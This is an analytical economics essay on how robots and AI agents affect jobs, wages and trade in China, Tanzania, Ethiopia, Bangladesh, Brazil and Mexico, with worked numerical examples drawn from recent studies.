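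The survey has too little detail on people's jobs to show who worked near a robot, so Giuntella and colleagues measured exposure by city. For each industry, they multiplied the national number of robots per thousand workers by the industry's share of the city's jobs in 2000, then added up the results. If the car industry has 20 robots per thousand workers and electronics has 5, a city with 30% of its jobs in cars and 10% in electronics has an exposure of 6.5. They used job shares from 2000 because few robots had arrived by then, so robots could not have influenced the shares.

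A simple comparison of cities could still mislead. Factories might buy robots because business is good or because workers are leaving, and either would affect employment even if robots had no effect. Giuntella and colleagues compared the same people across years, and allowed for fixed differences between cities and for changes that affected the whole country. They then recalculated exposure using the average spread of robots in nine European countries, and used only the part of Chinese exposure that this measure predicted. The job market in Wuhan doesn't affect whether a German car maker buys robots, so that part should reflect better robot technology instead of local conditions.

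| Outcome | Effect of one standard deviation more exposure |
|---|---|
| Chance of being employed | −5.4 percentage points |
| Chance of being unemployed | +4.3 percentage points |
| Chance of being outside the labour force | +1.2 percentage points |
| Hourly earnings of those still employed | −7.8% |
| Monthly hours of those still employed | +8.0% |
| Annual earnings of those still employed | No clear change |

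On average 81% of the sample had jobs, so the first result is a fall of almost 7%. People who kept their jobs earned less per hour but made up for it by working longer hours. The effect on participation is the least certain of the employment effects because it falls narrowly short of the usual levels of statistical significance. However, a direct comparison of 2010 with 2016 gives a similar and clearer result.

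Less educated and older workers did worst. Employment fell by 7.2 percentage points among people with a middle-school education or less, but there was no clear effect among those with at least three years of college. It fell by 6.9 points among people aged 45 to 59 and by 3.7 points among those under 25. Older workers in exposed cities were more likely to retire early, while younger ones took more training.

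The employment results look solid. They hold up when Giuntella and colleagues allow for trade, foreign investment and factories moving abroad, and when they leave out electronics, the industry that most influences the estimates. The earnings results are less reliable because people reported their own pay and hours, and usable pay data stop in 2014.

Multiplying 5.4 points by China's whole workforce would not give a reliable national estimate, though, because the method compares more exposed cities with less exposed ones. It therefore misses any effects robots had on all cities, such as cheaper goods or higher national income. The data also end before factories installed most of the robots they have now.

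### Why robot buyers hire

Firm-level studies often seem to reach the opposite conclusion. Giuntella and colleagues cite a study of Spanish manufacturers (Koch and colleagues, 2021), which found that firms with robots became more productive, spent a smaller share on labour and added jobs on balance.

Both findings can be true. Suppose two furniture makers each sell 500 chairs a year and employ 50 people. One buys robots and needs 6 workers for every 100 chairs instead of 10. It cuts its price, takes most of its rival's customers and sells 900 chairs, for which it needs 54 workers. The rival sells 100 chairs and keeps 10 workers. An economist who looks only at the firm with robots will find four new jobs, while one who looks at both firms will find 36 fewer. The two firms together would have to sell 1,600 chairs a year, 60% more than before, to keep all 100 people at work if the rival still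 sold 100.

Firms that are already growing may also be the likeliest to buy robots, in which case some of their hiring would have happened anyway.

The effect on an exporting country's jobs depends on where the rival is. If the second furniture maker is in Dongguan, China loses 36 jobs. If it is in another country, China gains four and the other country loses 40. Robots may therefore have eliminated fewer jobs in China than the domestic version of the example suggests, and more in other countries. City comparisons count the rival's losses only if they fall in the same city as the robots. Later cases cover American workers and poorer exporters, where the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Shock 2.0* (2025) already reports factory closures.

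### Guangdong in 2026

Exports surged in the first two months of 2026, but jobs in Guangdong province were disappearing and pay was falling, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in OODA Loop's *AI and Robots Are Increasingly Fueling China’s Export Boom*. In Guangzhou, the provincial capital, dozens of middle-aged day labourers were waiting in the street for factory agents to offer them work, and some earned nothing for months.

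*China's tech transformation is putting the 'world's factory' in a tough spot*, by He Huifeng in the South China Morning Post, reports much the same in nearby Dongguan, where a toy factory closed without warning one December morning. It had about 2,000 employees, many of whom had worked there for more than 15 years, and one woman in her forties asked where she would find her next job. A manager at a manufacturing firm said that one of Dongguan's 30 towns had over 500 hectares of empty factory space. The toy company, whose revenue had dropped by more than 40%, blamed shrinking demand for toys and changes in the global economy. In the decomposition, this is a shift between industries, which can happen without robots.

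Yet employers in the province also say they can't find enough workers. Sixth Tone reports that in one city known for microwaves and air conditioners, nearly 80% of companies were likely to adopt some automation by the end of the year, and young people prefer e-commerce or gig work to factory jobs. Both accounts can be true if employers want people who can run the new machines, or whom managers think young enough to learn, and the people on the street don't fit either description. Giuntella and colleagues' results by age are consistent with this. The provincial government has promised 5 billion yuan over three years for retraining.

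The job market looks calmer in national figures than on Guangzhou's streets. Urban unemployment was 5.1% in October 2026, and 3.9% among people aged 30 to 59, according to Xinhua's *China's job market remains stable, urban unemployment rate continues to fall* (2026). But these figures count people who deliver takeaway meals as employed and leave out migrants who give up and return to their villages. *Chinese blue-collar wage growth outpaces white-collar jobs’* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that pay has also grown faster for blue-collar workers than for office workers for six years running, and sees this as a sign of the gig economy's strength. This wage growth counts against the view that automation has ruined the market for manual work in general, though it is weak evidence about pay inside factories.

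### Ageing, empty flats and price wars

Part of the fall in employment is due to an ageing workforce. China had 301 million rural migrant workers in 2025, the people who filled its factories and building sites. Their average age was 43.3, the highest since records began in 2008, and almost a third were over 50, according to Caixin Global (2026). As these workers retire, factory employment can fall without layoffs, and robots may take over jobs that nobody wanted. Urban unemployment averaged 5.2% in 2025 and again in the first ten months of 2026, which fits a shrinking workforce better than mass layoffs.

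The property slump has left more people competing for the remaining jobs. More than 14 million workers left construction between 2021 and 2025, according to *Blue-collar workers propelled China's rise. Their jobs are vanishing* (Yang, 2026). Caixin Global reports that 13.8% of rural migrant workers worked in construction in 2025, down 5.2 percentage points in four years. Factories also lose orders when developers stop building. Cement output fell by 6.9% in 2025 and crude steel output by 4.4%.

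Some of the work has gone abroad. One man who had assembled iPhones on and off for 15 years told Yang of a "mass exodus" from Foxconn's plant in Zhengzhou around 2024, as the company moved production to India.

Price wars also reduce the hours and pay of workers who keep their jobs, which a count of jobs would miss. Factory-gate prices fell by 2.6% in 2025, and industrial firms used only 74.4% of their capacity. In Daily Sabah's *China factories cut shifts, lower costs amid tariff pressure*, the owner of a kitchen cabinet factory says rivals stopped selling to the United States because of tariffs and went after his customers in Australia. He had already halved his staff to 100 since the pandemic, and was now shortening shifts and asking people to take unpaid leave, aiming to cut his wage bill by about 30%.

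Profits at industrial firms recovered in 2026, rising 15.5% in the first nine months, according to Xinhua's *China's high-tech manufacturing powers October industrial growth* (2026). The recovery was uneven. In July, He Huifeng reported in *Why factories in southern China are feeling the squeeze* (2026) that some manufacturers had more orders, but their costs were reducing profits and investment.

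### Export income that few people spend

In the 100-worker economy, export income created jobs elsewhere only when residents spent it on local services. Suppose Chinese exporters earn an extra 100 yuan. If they and everyone who then receives the money spend half of each new yuan on local services, that spending adds up to another 100 yuan. If they spend a quarter, it adds up to about 33 yuan, and restaurants, clinics and hairdressers need about a third as many new workers.

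Much of the gain goes to foreign customers rather than becoming Chinese income, because competition can force a factory to cut its price by as much as automation lowers its costs. South Korea's chipmakers, by contrast, earned far more while their output rose only slightly.

Some export revenue also goes to imported parts and materials. The growth rates in Global Times imply that exports in the first eleven months of 2026 were about 4.4 trillion yuan higher than a year earlier, and that imports were 4.1 trillion higher. Not all of those imports went into exports, but net earnings from trade grew by only about 4% in yuan, compared with 18.1% for exports.

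China's surplus, about 6% of GDP in 2025, is money it earned abroad and did not spend there. As in the last row of the 100-worker table, the surplus becomes a claim on other countries, which may be useful later but doesn't create restaurant jobs in China now. Net exports contributed 1.6 percentage points of 2025's 5.0% growth, and consumption contributed 2.6. Fu Linghui, the statistics bureau's spokesperson, said in November 2026 that the imbalance between strong supply and weak demand at home "remained pronounced". China Briefing's *How did China's Economy Perform in October 2026?* (2026) reports soft retail sales in a month when exports rose by 35.2%.

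Robots do not seem to have caused the weak spending, at least at first. In an earlier version of their study, *How do Workers and Households Adjust to Robots?* (2022), Giuntella, Lu and Wang found no effect on consumption in households exposed to robots, which borrowed 10% more instead of spending less. Families can't keep borrowing more for ever, and falling house prices have since made many of them poorer. In the year to December 2025, prices of second-hand homes fell in all 70 of the large and medium-sized cities that the statistics bureau tracks.

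Insecure work gives people another reason to save. Only about 70 million of China's 240 million gig workers paid into social security in 2024, Yang reports, and those who don't pay may have no pension. One builder, Yang Changjun, used to contribute about $75 a month with help from his employers. Since long-term construction jobs became scarce, he has worked short stints and now pays around $265 a month by himself.

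## Tanzania and Ethiopia: capital-intensive factories where workers are plentiful

The larger factories in Tanzania and Ethiopia use a surprising amount of machinery, and most new factory jobs in both countries have been in small firms. Both governments put industry at the centre of their growth plans, and news reports called Ethiopia the China of Africa. China's exporters began with goods that take many workers to make and automated later, as wages rose. The Heckscher–Ohlin model predicts that Tanzania and Ethiopia would start with such goods too, because they have plenty of workers and little capital.

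*Africa's Manufacturing Puzzle* (Diao, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) studied these factories to explain an unusual pattern in African growth. Output per worker in 16 African countries grew by about 2.6% a year from 2001 to 2018, and 1.9 percentage points of that came from people moving into more productive kinds of work, for example from farming to trade or construction. Productivity growth within manufacturing, construction, transport, trade and business services contributed nothing. When East Asian economies began to grow rapidly, by contrast, their factories hired more workers and raised output per worker at the same time.

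### Which firms hire

Diao and colleagues assembled records that follow individual manufacturers with at least ten workers, covering about 3,500 firms in Tanzania between 2008 and 2016 and more than 9,000 in Ethiopia between 1996 and 2017. They first estimated growth within each firm, then estimated it for whole industries to include firms that opened or closed. They count a firm as large if it has 50 or more workers on average.

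In Tanzania, output per worker rose by about 8% a year within large firms, while the number of workers hardly changed. In smaller firms, output per worker showed no clear growth, but total employment rose by 8.6% a year, nearly doubling over the period. Most of the added jobs came from new firms.

The split between large and small firms is less clear in Ethiopia. Output per worker rose by an average of 6.4% a year, at similar rates in both groups. Employment grew by 6.3% a year in small firms and by 3.5% in large ones, which is fast enough to double in two decades. Ethiopia looks more like Tanzania when workshops with fewer than ten people are included. Separate surveys suggest that employment in workshops using powered machinery grew by around 17% a year between 2002 and 2014, while output per worker did not grow, though both estimates are imprecise. The average workshop had three employees.

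The Ethiopian records also missed many firms in the new industrial parks, which the government built to attract foreign investors. At Hawassa, Diao and colleagues could match only one of 20 firms to the records. Adding the missing firms' workers barely changed the growth estimates. But the data end in 2017, the year Hawassa opened, so they show little about the parks' later effect on employment.

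### More machinery than the country can spare

Diao and colleagues then compared capital per worker with the Czech Republic, a rich country that exports a lot of manufactured goods.

| Czech Republic = 100 | Tanzania | Ethiopia |
|---|---|---|
| GDP per person, adjusted for prices | 6.6 | 5.2 |
| Capital per worker, whole economy | 11.3 | 3.7 |
| Capital per worker, manufacturers with ten or more workers | 42.6 | 20.2 |
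| Exporters | 43.5 | 21.3 |
| Large firms, in the records before 2010 | 33.3 | 17.5 |
| Large firms, new since 2010 | 58.7 | 24.1 |
| Most capital-intensive tenth of large firms | 242.0 | 80.8 |

(The article's own table has the two whole-economy figures the wrong way round, but its text gives them in this order.)

Some of the gap between factories and the rest of the economy is unsurprising, because the whole-economy figure includes farmers who work with hand tools, and the manufacturing figure leaves out the smallest workshops, which presumably use the least capital. But in Vietnam, capital per worker in manufacturing has stayed close to the national average.

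The exporters are harder to reconcile with the theory, because they use as much capital per worker as other manufacturers. The most capital-intensive tenth of large firms produce about a quarter of manufacturing value added with less than a tenth of the workers.

Little of the factories' income goes to workers. Payroll makes up 13% of value added in Tanzania and 11% in Ethiopia, compared with just under 40% in Czech manufacturing. These shares are probably too low, because Diao and colleagues subtract only raw materials from sales, which leaves other purchases, such as transport, in value added. In United Nations data, payroll is about 20% of value added in sub-Saharan Africa, still the lowest share of seven world regions.

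### Two ways to make a shirt

In the earlier example of the shoe factories, the poorer country kept its workers because machines cost more there. Diao and colleagues think this has become harder to do. Most new manufacturing technology comes from rich countries, where labour is expensive, so engineers design it to save labour. Rodrik and Stiglitz (2024), in *A New Growth Strategy for Developing Nations*, add that the multinationals that run international supply chains set standards of quality that labour-intensive production struggles to meet. (Dani Rodrik is also an author of the African study.)

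Suppose a factory can make 100 shirts mostly by hand or mostly by machine, and then a better machine becomes available. Cloth costs the same with each method, so the table leaves it out.

| Method | Hours of work | Other costs | Total at $0.80 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 40 | $10 | $42.00 |
| Older machine | 10 | $40 | $48.00 |
| Newer machine | 2 | $30 | $31.60 |

Hand work is cheaper than the older machine at any wage below $1 an hour. For hand work to compete with the newer machine, the wage would have to fall from 80 cents to 53 cents, or by about a third. If foreign buyers also reject more of the handmade shirts, at a cost of $10 per 100, the wage would have to fall to 26 cents. If the rejects cost $20 per 100, hand work is more expensive than the newer machine at any wage above zero.

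Once the factory switches, it needs a twentieth of the labour for each shirt, so it would have to sell 20 times as many shirts to keep all its workers.

The new machine helps rich countries more than it helps the African factory. Suppose factories in rich countries pay $10 an hour, get either machine for $10 less than the African factory does, and set the world price at their own costs. The new machine then lowers the world price of 100 shirts from $130 to $40. If the African factory adopts it too, its cost advantage shrinks from $88 to $8.40. If it keeps making shirts by hand, it loses $2 on every hundred.

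Mechanised factories are also harder to expand. Diao and colleagues argue that a poor country can find more labourers without raising wages much, but soon runs short of capital, technicians and reliable power. A mechanised factory's costs therefore climb faster as it grows, and it may end up producing less than it did by hand. Small firms that sell to local customers don't face the same pressure, so they can keep their old methods and go on hiring. de Souza and Rodrigo (2026), in *Automation and Appropriate Technology*, also see a mismatch between automation, which requires capital, and developing countries, which have little of it.

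The argument rests on a diagram, and Diao and colleagues did not measure the costs of actual machines. Their firm records give it modest support. If the rest of an industry has 10% more capital per worker, employment at a large firm is about 0.7% lower in Ethiopia and 0.6% lower in Tanzania. (The article's text gives declines of 7% and 6% for 1% more capital per worker, a hundred times what its own coefficients imply.) The link is strongest in Vietnam, where employment is 3% lower for the same 10% difference, yet employment in Vietnam's larger factories has boomed, so other factors must matter more.

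Some products are also still labour-intensive. In Vietnam, Ethiopia and Tanzania, sewing clothes takes much less capital per worker than spinning or weaving cloth. Vietnam moved far more of its workers into clothing, while Ethiopia and Tanzania have a larger share of theirs in textiles, which is partly why their factories are capital-intensive.

### Power, wages and skills

Expensive electricity is a poor explanation for heavy use of machines, since it should make hand work more attractive. But together with slow or costly transport, it might explain why few clothing factories opened. Diao and colleagues doubt that a bad business environment is to blame, because new firms made up 37% of Tanzanian manufacturers in an average year and 28% of Ethiopian ones, compared with 20% in Vietnam. The share of new firms is weak evidence, because firms also disappeared about twice as fast as in Vietnam,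 and a country where people keep opening small workshops may still be a bad place to run a factory that exports on a deadline.

Labour may be expensive even in a poor country if wages are high relative to what workers produce. Diao and colleagues cite research by Gelb, Ramachandran and Meyer, who found that African labour generally costs more than incomes would suggest, but who named Ethiopia as a cheap location. The low payroll shares also suggest that high wages are not why the factories are capital-intensive. If pay is 12% of value added, a 10% pay cut saves only about 1% of value added. But firms that had already replaced expensive workers with machines could have low payroll shares too, so the shares are evidence against high wages as the cause only if machines cannot easily replace workers, as Diao and colleagues believe.

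A shortage of skills largely fits their account, because newer machines need people who can run and repair them. Training could help factories produce more, but it would not bring back the 38 hours of hand work in the shirt example. Exports can also boom despite a skill shortage. Rodrik and Stiglitz note that foreign investors in Vietnam, including Samsung, complain of a shortage too.

Diao and colleagues found no gap in the middle of the firm size distribution, and the small firms were less productive than the large ones. If lack of credit were also keeping promising small firms from growing, there should be such a gap, with many tiny firms, some large ones and few in between.

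The technology argument is the best explanation of why large factories use so much capital. It is less convincing as the full explanation for the shortage of factory jobs, since Vietnam could buy the same machines.

### Forty years of trade in 397 industries

If machines have eroded the advantage of cheap labour, the effect should appear in trade between many countries. Kikuchi (2023), in *Automation and Comparative Advantage*, looked for this effect in 58 countries' exports from 397 manufacturing industries, at five-year intervals from 1980 to 2015. Kikuchi argues, as in the shirt example, that automation cuts costs most where wages are high and the work needs little education, so rich countries gain ground in industries where poor countries used to have the advantage.

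For each year, Kikuchi estimated the number β in this equation:

ln X = β × α × ln(L/H) + controls

- X is the value of one country's exports to another in one industry.
- α is the share of the industry's wages that goes to production workers, measured in the United States.
- L/H is the number of less educated adults in the exporting country for each college-educated one.
- The controls remove anything specific to a pair of countries, such as distance, and anything specific to the importer's demand for an industry's goods.

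If β is positive, countries with many less-educated workers export relatively more from industries that rely on production workers, as Heckscher and Ohlin would expect.

| Year | β |
|---|---|
| 1980 | 1.74 |
| 1990 | 1.57 |
| 2000 | 0.78 |
| 2005 | −0.31 |
| 2015 | −0.61 |

The old pattern disappeared and then slightly reversed. The change came entirely from cars and electronics, the two industries with by far the most robots. In the other industries, education mattered as much as before. In Kikuchi's model of world trade, the advantage of less educated countries in low-skill industries did not decline when automation was held at its 1990 level.

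The results call for caution because the simulation covers 38 countries and 18 broad industries, and infers automation outside the United States from American wage shares and the number of robots in each country. Walsh, in *Automation and Comparative Advantage*, a set of slides responding to the paper, also questions whether the timing fits, since β had already halved by 2000, when factories had far fewer robots than they do now.

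Moving assembly abroad could also make a country with less educated workers look like an exporter of high-skill goods, without any robots. A phone assembled by Chinese workers may contain chips designed by American engineers, but trade statistics credit the whole phone to China. Kikuchi tested this explanation in a 2025 doctoral thesis, *Essays on Technology and Trade*, and found that the old pattern had weakened more in countries and industries with more automation, but not in those with more offshoring.

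*Does Skill Abundance Still Matter?* (Kikuchi 2026) makes more modest claims than the earlier work. It reports that the advantage of skilled countries in skilled industries "disappeared by the 2000s", does not mention a reversal, and gives lower trade costs as a cause alongside automation. The disappearance looks well established, but how much of it automation explains is still uncertain. Kikuchi's 2023 estimates also give large exporters more weight, so they are weak evidence about Tanzania or Ethiopia in particular.

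### Bangladesh's garment workers

Rodrik and Stiglitz call Bangladesh, a poor country whose clothing exports gave work to millions of people, more an apparent exception to this pattern than a real one. The country has struggled to move into other industries, its manufacturers complain of skill shortages, and over 90% of employment in textiles and garments is informal. Diao and colleagues add that capital per worker has risen quickly as machines have begun to replace low-skilled workers.

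Some accounts claim that garment exports tripled in dollar value between 2010 and 2024 with little change in employment. The evidence on machinery makes this plausible but doesn't confirm it. Employment is hard to measure because so much of the work is informal, and part of the increase in export value may reflect higher prices. If prices rose by a quarter, the volume of exports would be 2.4 times as large, not three times. If the claim is right, export revenue per worker grew by about 8% a year, similar to the growth in output per worker in Tanzania's large firms.

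Even then, Bangladesh would have kept its garment jobs, which is better than never having had them. Countries that enter the industry later may gain fewer jobs. In Vietnam, large foreign garment makers that arrived after 2014 use four to five times as much capital per worker as earlier arrivals, so a new clothing factory in Africa may employ far fewer people than a Bangladeshi one did in its early years.

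### Shops, street vendors and small firms

Rodrik and Stiglitz conclude that manufacturing can no longer lead growth in most poor countries, though a few small ones may still find a niche. They propose investment in green industry and in services that employ many people. They worry mainly about how productive jobs are, rather than how many there are, which they think sensible economic policy can take care of. Few people in a poor country can afford to be unemployed, so someone who can't get factory work usually ends up selling things on the street or farming a small plot.

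The green part of the plan needs large upfront investments, and Rodrik and Stiglitz acknowledge that many poor countries have crushing debts and can no longer borrow on financial markets.

Rodrik makes the case for services in Social Europe's *How I Became a Manufacturing Skeptic*. He estimates that 1.5 billion of the developing world's two billion workers have jobs that need no university education and face no competition through trade or offshoring. Factories cannot absorb that many people. He wants governments to help small businesses with training and certification, encourage digital platforms to use local workers and suppliers, and provide AI tools suited to local conditions. To show that services can drive growth, he cites research by Fan, Peters and Zilibotti that traced much of India's growth to shops, hotels and other consumer services.

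He also mentions similar findings for fast-growing African economies. These seem to conflict with the African study he co-wrote, in which trade, transport and other urban industries had no productivity growth on average. Some of the disagreement may arise because the output of a shop or restaurant is difficult to measure, but the case for services in Africa is far from settled.

Local demand also limits how much local services can grow. Unlike a shirt factory, which can export, a food stall can sell only to people nearby. If every stall on a street becomes twice as productive, the owners must find twice as many customers, cut their prices or close some of the stalls. Local services also don't earn the foreign currency that pays for imported fuel and machines.

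Other countries hoped to avoid both problems by following India, which sells software and office work to foreign companies. AI can now do some of this work, such as answering customers' questions and writing routine code, so a foreign company may no longer need to hire people in Bangalore or Nairobi. Rodrik's plan avoids the direct threat because it concentrates on services that nobody can import. But call-centre workers spend their wages at local restaurants and hairdressers, and these businesses lose customers when export income falls, as in the 100-worker economy.

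Venkatesan (2026), in *The real choice confronting developing countries*, replies to Rodrik that AI could raise productivity in both services and manufacturing. A vegetable seller with a phone can forecast demand and waste less stock, and a farmer can get advice in Amharic or Swahili. Venkatesan claims that digital advice raises small farmers' productivity by an average of 30% and that a vendor using AI can double her earnings in 18 months, but gives no source for either figure. A vendor might double her earnings by taking customers from other vendors, but that gain would disappear once they all had the same app. Venkatesan also warns that online platforms could take the extra earnings in fees, and some of the money would go abroad to pay for foreign AI.

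The same article says, again without a source, that a garment factory now needs 50 workers with AI tools instead of 500. Venkatesan expects cheaper clothes to raise sales enough to create work for the other 450 in supply and distribution. The factory would have to sell ten times as many clothes to rehire them all itself.

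## Brazil and Mexico: paying for imported AI services

The local services that Rodrik favours can import part of their work even when all their customers are domestic. An accounting firm in São Paulo, for example, can pay a foreign company for AI agents, programs that carry out whole tasks such as preparing a set of accounts. Part of what the firm's Brazilian clients pay then leaves the country.

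*Burning the Bridge* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models a country where many firms replace workers with imported AI agents, with Brazil and Mexico as examples. Each firm saves money, but together the firms can make the country poorer, because it has to earn the foreign currency to pay for the agents.

The model does not show that this has happened in either country. Levy Yeyati takes the shares of spending and income from national accounts for 2014, long before firms could use AI agents. He does not observe agents replacing workers, what the agents cost to run or how hard their suppliers bargain, so he tries a range of values for each.

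### Three sectors and a lowest wage

The tradable sector sells at the world market price. Local services sell only to residents but can use agents, as the accounting firm does. The third sector is work that only people can do, such as personal care. To fit real industries into the model, Levy Yeyati counts a service industry as tradable if it exports at least 10% of its output, and he puts construction, health and education in the human-only sector. Brazilian households spend about 36% of their money on tradables, 35% on local services and 28% on human-only work. In Mexico the shares are 33%, 42% and 25%.

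When agents take over tasks, the displaced workers look for jobs elsewhere, which can push wages down until they reach the lowest level people will accept. If nobody will work for less than $3 an hour after tax, and tax takes a quarter of pay, employers have to offer at least $4. Everyone in the model has work until the wage falls to $4, after which employers buy fewer hours instead of paying less. This wage floor has an effect like that of the minimum wage in Brecher's model, but it comes from what workers will accept.

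The price of an agent depends on bargaining. Suppose a task costs $10 when a local accountant does it and $1 when a foreign supplier's agent does it, so that switching saves $9. The supplier's bargaining share is the part of the saving that the supplier keeps. With a share of one-third, it charges $4, which covers its cost and leaves it $3, and the accounting firm saves $6. In general:

price = share × local cost + (1 − share) × supplier's cost

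If the supplier's cost fell from $1 to nothing, the price would fall only from $4 to $3.33. A supplier with a share of 0.15 charges more than 15% of the local cost, however cheap computing becomes.

### Earning the foreign currency

Levy Yeyati assumes that the country cannot borrow more abroad, so it has to pay for agents with exports. That limits how much its residents can spend:

E = (1 − μT)YT / (γT + γNμN)

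- E is total spending by residents before consumption tax, which equals national income here because trade balances.
- YT is the value of everything the tradable sector produces.
- μT is the share of the tradable sector's revenue that goes to foreign suppliers of agents.
- γT and γN are the shares of residents' spending that go to tradables and to local services.
- μN is the share of local services' revenue that goes to foreign suppliers of agents.

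The numerator is what the country keeps from its tradable production. The denominator is the amount of tradables each unit of spending uses. Residents buy some of these directly, and the country exports the rest to pay for the AI agents used in its local services. Human-only work doesn't appear in the fraction because it uses no foreign currency.

Suppose γT is 0.3, γN is 0.4, tradable output is 30 and nobody uses agents. Spending is 30 ÷ 0.3, or 100. If local service firms start sending a tenth of their revenue abroad, μN rises to 0.1 and the denominator rises from 0.3 to 0.34. Spending falls by about 12%, to 88.2. To keep spending at 100, the tradable sector would have to raise output from 30 to 34, or about 13%.

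The fall of 12 is much larger than a tenth of the original spending on local services, which is only 4. This is because the country has to give up tradable goods to pay for the agents, and residents spend only 30 cents of each dollar on tradables. They therefore have to cut their total spending by much more than the amount they free for export. When spending has fallen to 88.2, their purchases of tradables have fallen by 3.5, which equals the new bill for agents. Most of the cut falls on local businesses, much as in the 100-worker economy when export income stays abroad.

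### The same agent in two industries

An exporter whose costs fall can sell more abroad at the world price, and the extra sales help pay for the AI agents. But an accounting firm with only Brazilian clients earns no foreign currency when it cuts its costs. Once wages have reached their lowest level, wider use of agents in local services therefore reduces national income, as long as foreign costs stay the same and exporters do not expand for some other reason.

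Cheap agents don't prevent this fall in income. In the basic model, firms spend a fixed share of revenue on each task, so when agents are cheaper, firms buy more work from them and send the same share abroad. Income still falls in the versions where Levy Yeyati lets the share change.

The table applies the model's formulas to his Brazilian shares. In each row, agents take over a tenth of the tasks in one sector, starting from none, while some people are out of work at the lowest wage. (These are illustrations, not results from the paper.)

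| Where agents take over | Price of an agent, as a share of the local cost | National income | Consumption | Paid hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tradables | 80% | −2.8% | −2.0% | −4.5% |
| Tradables | 50% | +3.8% | +2.6% | +2.0% |
| Local services | 80% | −4.6% | −2.9% | −5.8% |
| Local services | 50% | −4.6% | −2.1% | −5.8% |
| Local services | 10% | −4.6% | +0.7% | −5.8% |

Exporters can also make the country poorer by using agents that cost nearly as much as workers, because money goes abroad in return for a small saving. If agents cost half as much as local workers, however, exports grow enough to raise total employment, even though agents take over some of the work.

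Carers and builders lose hours when accounting firms adopt agents, even though no agent can do their work. In the last three rows, hours in the human-only sector fall by 4.6%, in line with national income, because residents have less to spend. Output per paid hour in local services rises in all three rows, so the change would look like a success if judged by productivity alone.

The last row also shows that consumption can rise while income falls. Agents that cost a tenth as much as local workers make services much cheaper, so residents can buy slightly more in total with less money. But this is a national average, and cheaper accounting does little to make up for a displaced accountant's lost pay.

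Supporting people who lose work also becomes harder. Suppose 10% of potential working hours are unused before local services adopt agents, and the government pays a benefit for each unused hour. A 5.8% fall in paid hours raises the unused share to about 15%. The benefit bill grows by about half, while taxable spending shrinks by 4.6%. An equal grant to every resident would cost the same as before, but it would also need a higher tax rate.

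### How cheap is cheap enough?

For Brazil, Levy Yeyati calculates that wider use of agents in local services is certain to reduce value added at constant prices if the supplier's bargaining share is above about 0.15. In tradables, the threshold is about 0.66. For Mexico, the thresholds are 0.17 in local services and 0.45 in tradables.

These numbers are easier to interpret as prices. In Brazilian local services, wider use of agents raises value added at constant prices only if the agents cost less than about 15% of the local cost, compared with 66% in tradables. A supplier whose bargaining share is above the threshold never charges that little. If its share is below the threshold, the result depends on the actual price.

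The thresholds apply to a small increase in the use of agents, starting from none, in a country where wages are at their lowest level and some people are out of work. They also assume that:

- suppliers' costs, their bargaining shares and local workers' skills stay the same
- the government doesn't tax agents
- the country gets no extra money from abroad
- the world price of its exports doesn't change

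The assumption about wages matters most. If wages can fall far enough for everyone to find other work, agents that save money raise value added at constant prices in both sectors. When Levy Yeyati starts wages well above their lowest level, consumption does not fall in some of his comparisons at any bargaining share he tries.

Wages in Brazil and Mexico probably have no firm lower limit, because people who lose a formal job often work for themselves. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodríguez Repeti, 2026) models this directly. AI is again an import with a price, but informal local work absorbs people who leave formal jobs. Whether people move into or out of informal work depends on how easily AI can replace formal workers. Levy Yeyati's human-only sector also absorbs some displaced workers, so in practice much of the harm might appear as lower earnings for street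 vendors and cleaners, with few people counted as unemployed.

The threshold for local services is fairly stable, staying between 0.14 and 0.30 across both countries, two sets of accounts and several industry classifications. The Mexican threshold for tradables is much less certain. Labour receives only about a fifth of income in Mexico's tradable sector, and Levy Yeyati treats the rest as a return on resources that firms can't expand. Under that assumption, output responds little to lower costs, but he warns that profits may not represent such resources. If Mexican exporters responded as strongly as American factories do in research he cites, the threshold would rise from 0.45 to between 0.68 and 0.79.

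Agents may well cost less than 15% of local labour for some tasks. Levy Yeyati cites figures from Stanford's AI Index showing that the list price of a given quality of AI text fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process) between November 2022 and October 2024. But the price an accounting firm pays for finished accounts also depends on how much text an agent uses and what the supplier charges. Nobody has measured that price across an industry, so we don't know which side of the threshold Brazil is on.

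### When every exporter has agents

The favourable result for exporters depends on a steady world price, which may fall if foreign competitors adopt agents too. At the lowest wage, each 1% fall in the export price reduces national income by about 2.4% in Brazil and 1.3% in Mexico. Brazil loses more because its exporters respond more strongly to changes in price or cost, which is also why they gain more from cheap agents.

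Athey and Scott Morton (2025) warn in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* that worldwide adoption of AI may push down export prices. A Brazilian software firm would then have cheaper agents but also earn less from each sale.

### What a monopolist would charge

Levy Yeyati assumes values for the supplier's bargaining share, while Athey and Scott Morton derive the price a foreign monopolist would charge. In their main model, the country has two industries, both selling only at home. If firms in one industry adopt AI, they no longer need unskilled workers, and those workers all move to the other industry. Everyone still has a job, but the crowding lowers unskilled wages.

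Suppose a service takes $4 of skilled labour and $6 of unskilled labour, and AI replaces only the unskilled part. If the monopolist charges only for use, firms will pay at most $6. As they adopt AI, displaced workers drive down the unskilled wage. If it falls by a third and skilled pay doesn't change, producing the service without AI would cost $8, including $4 for unskilled labour, so the monopolist can charge at most $4. The fall in wages limits the monopolist's price but doesn't benefit the workers.

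Athey and Scott Morton find that the monopolist usually charges as much as firms are willing to pay. The firms then save almost nothing, and their fees go abroad. In Levy Yeyati's terms, the supplier's share is close to one, far above any of his thresholds.

In this model, a small increase in the price of AI doesn't lead firms to rehire displaced workers, because firms use AI either for all the unskilled work or for none of it. The increase only makes services more expensive. Athey and Scott Morton call this "double harm", since cheap AI can lower displaced workers' real wages and a later rise in its price can lower them again. But if the other industry needs skilled and unskilled workers in nearly fixed proportions, unskilled workers may instead gain a little from the price rise when skilled workers return to that industry.

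The monopolist can also charge each firm a fixed fee for access. Some firms then close or never open, which leaves customers with less choice. If a government caps only the charge for use, the monopolist may raise the access fee, so Athey and Scott Morton recommend regulating both.

A supplier may also be able to charge more over time. If few people in a country do accounts by hand, fewer will learn how. Athey and Scott Morton raised this as a question for research, and Levy Yeyati added it to his model. In the earlier example, the local cost was $10, the supplier's cost was $1 and the price was $4. If lost skills raise the local cost to $16 by the time the contract ends, the supplier can charge $6 for the same task. No single firm can prevent this loss of skills by keeping a few accountants, because the country's supply of skills depends on what all firms do.

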